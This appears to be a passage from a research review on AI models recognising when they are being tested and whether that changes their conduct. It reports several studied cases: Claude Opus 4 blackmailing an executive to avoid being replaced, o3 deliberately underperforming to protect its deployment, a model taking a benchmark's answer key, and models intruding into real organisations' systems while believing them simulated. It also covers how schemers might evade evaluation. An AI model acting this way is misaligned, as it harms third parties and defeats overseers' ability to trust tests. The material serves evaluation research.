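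Different measures of test awareness can give opposite results. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested was higher than in recent models, but that data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the reverse. Anthropic thinks the Petri result is wrong. It also warned in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

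Models suspect tests in real use as well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives much higher rates from a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published at OpenAI in November 2026. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test called "respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. Hsu and Arnesen chose real cases that resembled a safety test, which probably explains part of the gap between their rates and Schoen and Nitishinskaya's.

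*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told in the system prompt that they were deployed still put the probability of being in an evaluation at 15 to 55 per cent. With no system prompt, the probability was about the same or higher.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early case in which suspicion changed a model's decision. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment, so it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it would cheat, and answered correctly.

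In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for this effect across many runs of one scenario. Claude Opus 4 handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to first consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

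*I must delete the evidence* cites this study as evidence that models choose to behave well only in tests, but the comparison can't establish that. The researchers didn't control whether the model concluded in each run that the scenario was a test. Whatever led it to call the scenario a test may also have made blackmail less likely.

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal representations of being in a test. According to the result quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one of these representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above Opus 4.5's but below Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects, as did random changes made for comparison.

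The increase was mainly in misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, according to another passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests indicate. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because suppressing the representation would increase misuse in either case.

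peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the prompt instead. The model faced a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models took the shortcut.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
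| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The difference for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and compared the two prompts in only one environment. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the model may have responded to that hint as well as to being told it was in a test. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models on a larger set of such traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw. This suggests it mostly avoids traps it can recognise.

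In other cases, models behave worse when they suspect a test. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen think the model's guess about what the test measured was what mattered. The model respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of the test runs where it guessed correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading. In the latter runs, it presumably mistook the warning for a planted instruction.

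Here too, the researchers didn't control the models' guesses about whether they were being tested, and the real cases only approximately matched the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* claims only that a model's guess can help explain the gap between test results and real use. It adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

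Models can also become more aware of being tested without behaving better. The 2025 study with Apollo Research found that remarks about testing affected how often the released o3 misbehaved. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that as stated awareness rose tenfold during the earlier training, the rate of misaligned actions in many alignment tests stayed high or increased.

In one test that pressures the model to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent late in that training to 0.7 per cent in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

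Developers reveal little about how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour overall. Anthropic described the effect as modest for Sonnet 5. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic defines the 43 per cent as the transcripts in which awareness seemed to affect a choice, but readers can't tell whether it made the choice better or worse.

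### Taking the real world for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

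In each run, the model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a piece of secret information. The prompt told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment, there was in fact a connection. All the models considered at some point whether their targets were real, but they responded differently:

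- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked one organisation in four separate runs. In all four, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that its plan would be an attack if it were on the real internet, and wrote that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation. Its reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities behind the connection's security certificates, which were genuine, and that the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and its malicious code ran on 15 real systems.
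- **An internal research model** assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated. It then noticed that a system it had already entered had no connection with the exercise. It concluded that the system was real and stopped.

The genuine certificates and correct year that Mythos 5 gave as reasons are what it would have seen on the real internet, so neither was good evidence of a simulation. The prompt was much better evidence. Security tests often include realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a model has left the test.

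Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, and says that a model that recognised a system as real continued because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports that this assumption appeared in the reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, so false belief does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

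An agent that cared about real outcomes and was unsure whether it was in a simulation would have been more careful. Suppose the harm of attacking a real company is 1,000 times the benefit of completing the test by attacking a simulated one. The agent should then stop once its credence that the company is real exceeds 1 in 1,001. To continue, Mythos 5 would have needed to be about 99.9% confident that it was in a simulation, which it could hardly have justified.

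Anthropic's published principles for Claude recommend this kind of caution. In a passage that cheema quotes, Anthropic allows the model to mention that it suspects a test but calls it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". But a test of hacking ability works only if the model is willing to attack something that looks real. A model that always followed the advice might refuse, and the developer wouldn't learn what it could do.

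### How well the theory's assumptions hold

The theory's best-supported assumption is that AI systems are uncertain whether they are being tested or deployed. Models suspect tests in real use, do not mention that they are being tested in many tests, and remain doubtful when a prompt tells them that they are deployed. A developer can use this uncertainty even if its tests are not perfectly disguised. In the evaluation game, a long series of tests exposes a misaligned AI if everything it might observe in deployment also occurs in some tests.

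Hsu and Arnesen's figures suggest that this condition can hold. The models did not mention an evaluation in at least 16 per cent of the test runs, so runs without a mention were only about two to six times as likely in real use as in the test. If the models in those runs had noticed no sign of a test, then noticing no sign would be far from proof of deployment. But models can suspect a test without saying so, so noticing no sign may be stronger evidence than these figures imply. Models' uncertainty is also less orderly than the credences game theorists assume, since a model can switch between stated beliefs in a single run or treat the date as proof.

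The evidence that models care about deployment is mixed, but concern for deployment does seem to affect a minority of runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared two versions of one test. In the first, the model learns that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment, and in the second, that scoring below that level will. Awareness increased significantly during o3's training only in the first version, where the model could protect its deployment by underperforming. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment or for its capabilities were at least part of the reason.

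In other cases, the model seems to aim for success in the test itself. During training, o3 reasoned about maximising its reward and wanting to "pass". Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a public benchmark of web research and got the answer key instead of doing the research, according to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*. Kumari reports that OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems after becoming focused on solving an evaluation. For an AI that values a good score, the test has a payoff, contrary to the evaluation game's assumption that nothing is at stake in a test. The AI's behaviour then depends on what it thinks the test rewards, and if it knows that nobody is grading it after release, the developer can learn little from good test results.

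Consistent optimisation has the least support. Language models can write sensible strategies for open-source games on request, but that doesn't mean they follow a strategy of their own across tests and deployment. A misaligned AI that wanted to be deployed would behave at least as well when it suspected a test as when it didn't, but all six of Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved worse when they suspected one. The UK institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested.

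A capable schemer might leave little evidence, however. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* raises the possibility that a sophisticated schemer would deliberately look misaligned in a test if it distrusted the clues about whether it was being tested. Fable 5.2's behaviour changed after one line was added, which is closer to what the theory predicts, but this result comes from a single small experiment.

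Training could also make models fit the theory even if the models do no long-term planning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then try to improve the model's results. This process misses misbehaviour that occurs only when nobody is watching, so repeated rounds may favour models that behave badly only then. Selection had a similar effect on the self-copying programs, which came to copy slowly only during tests.
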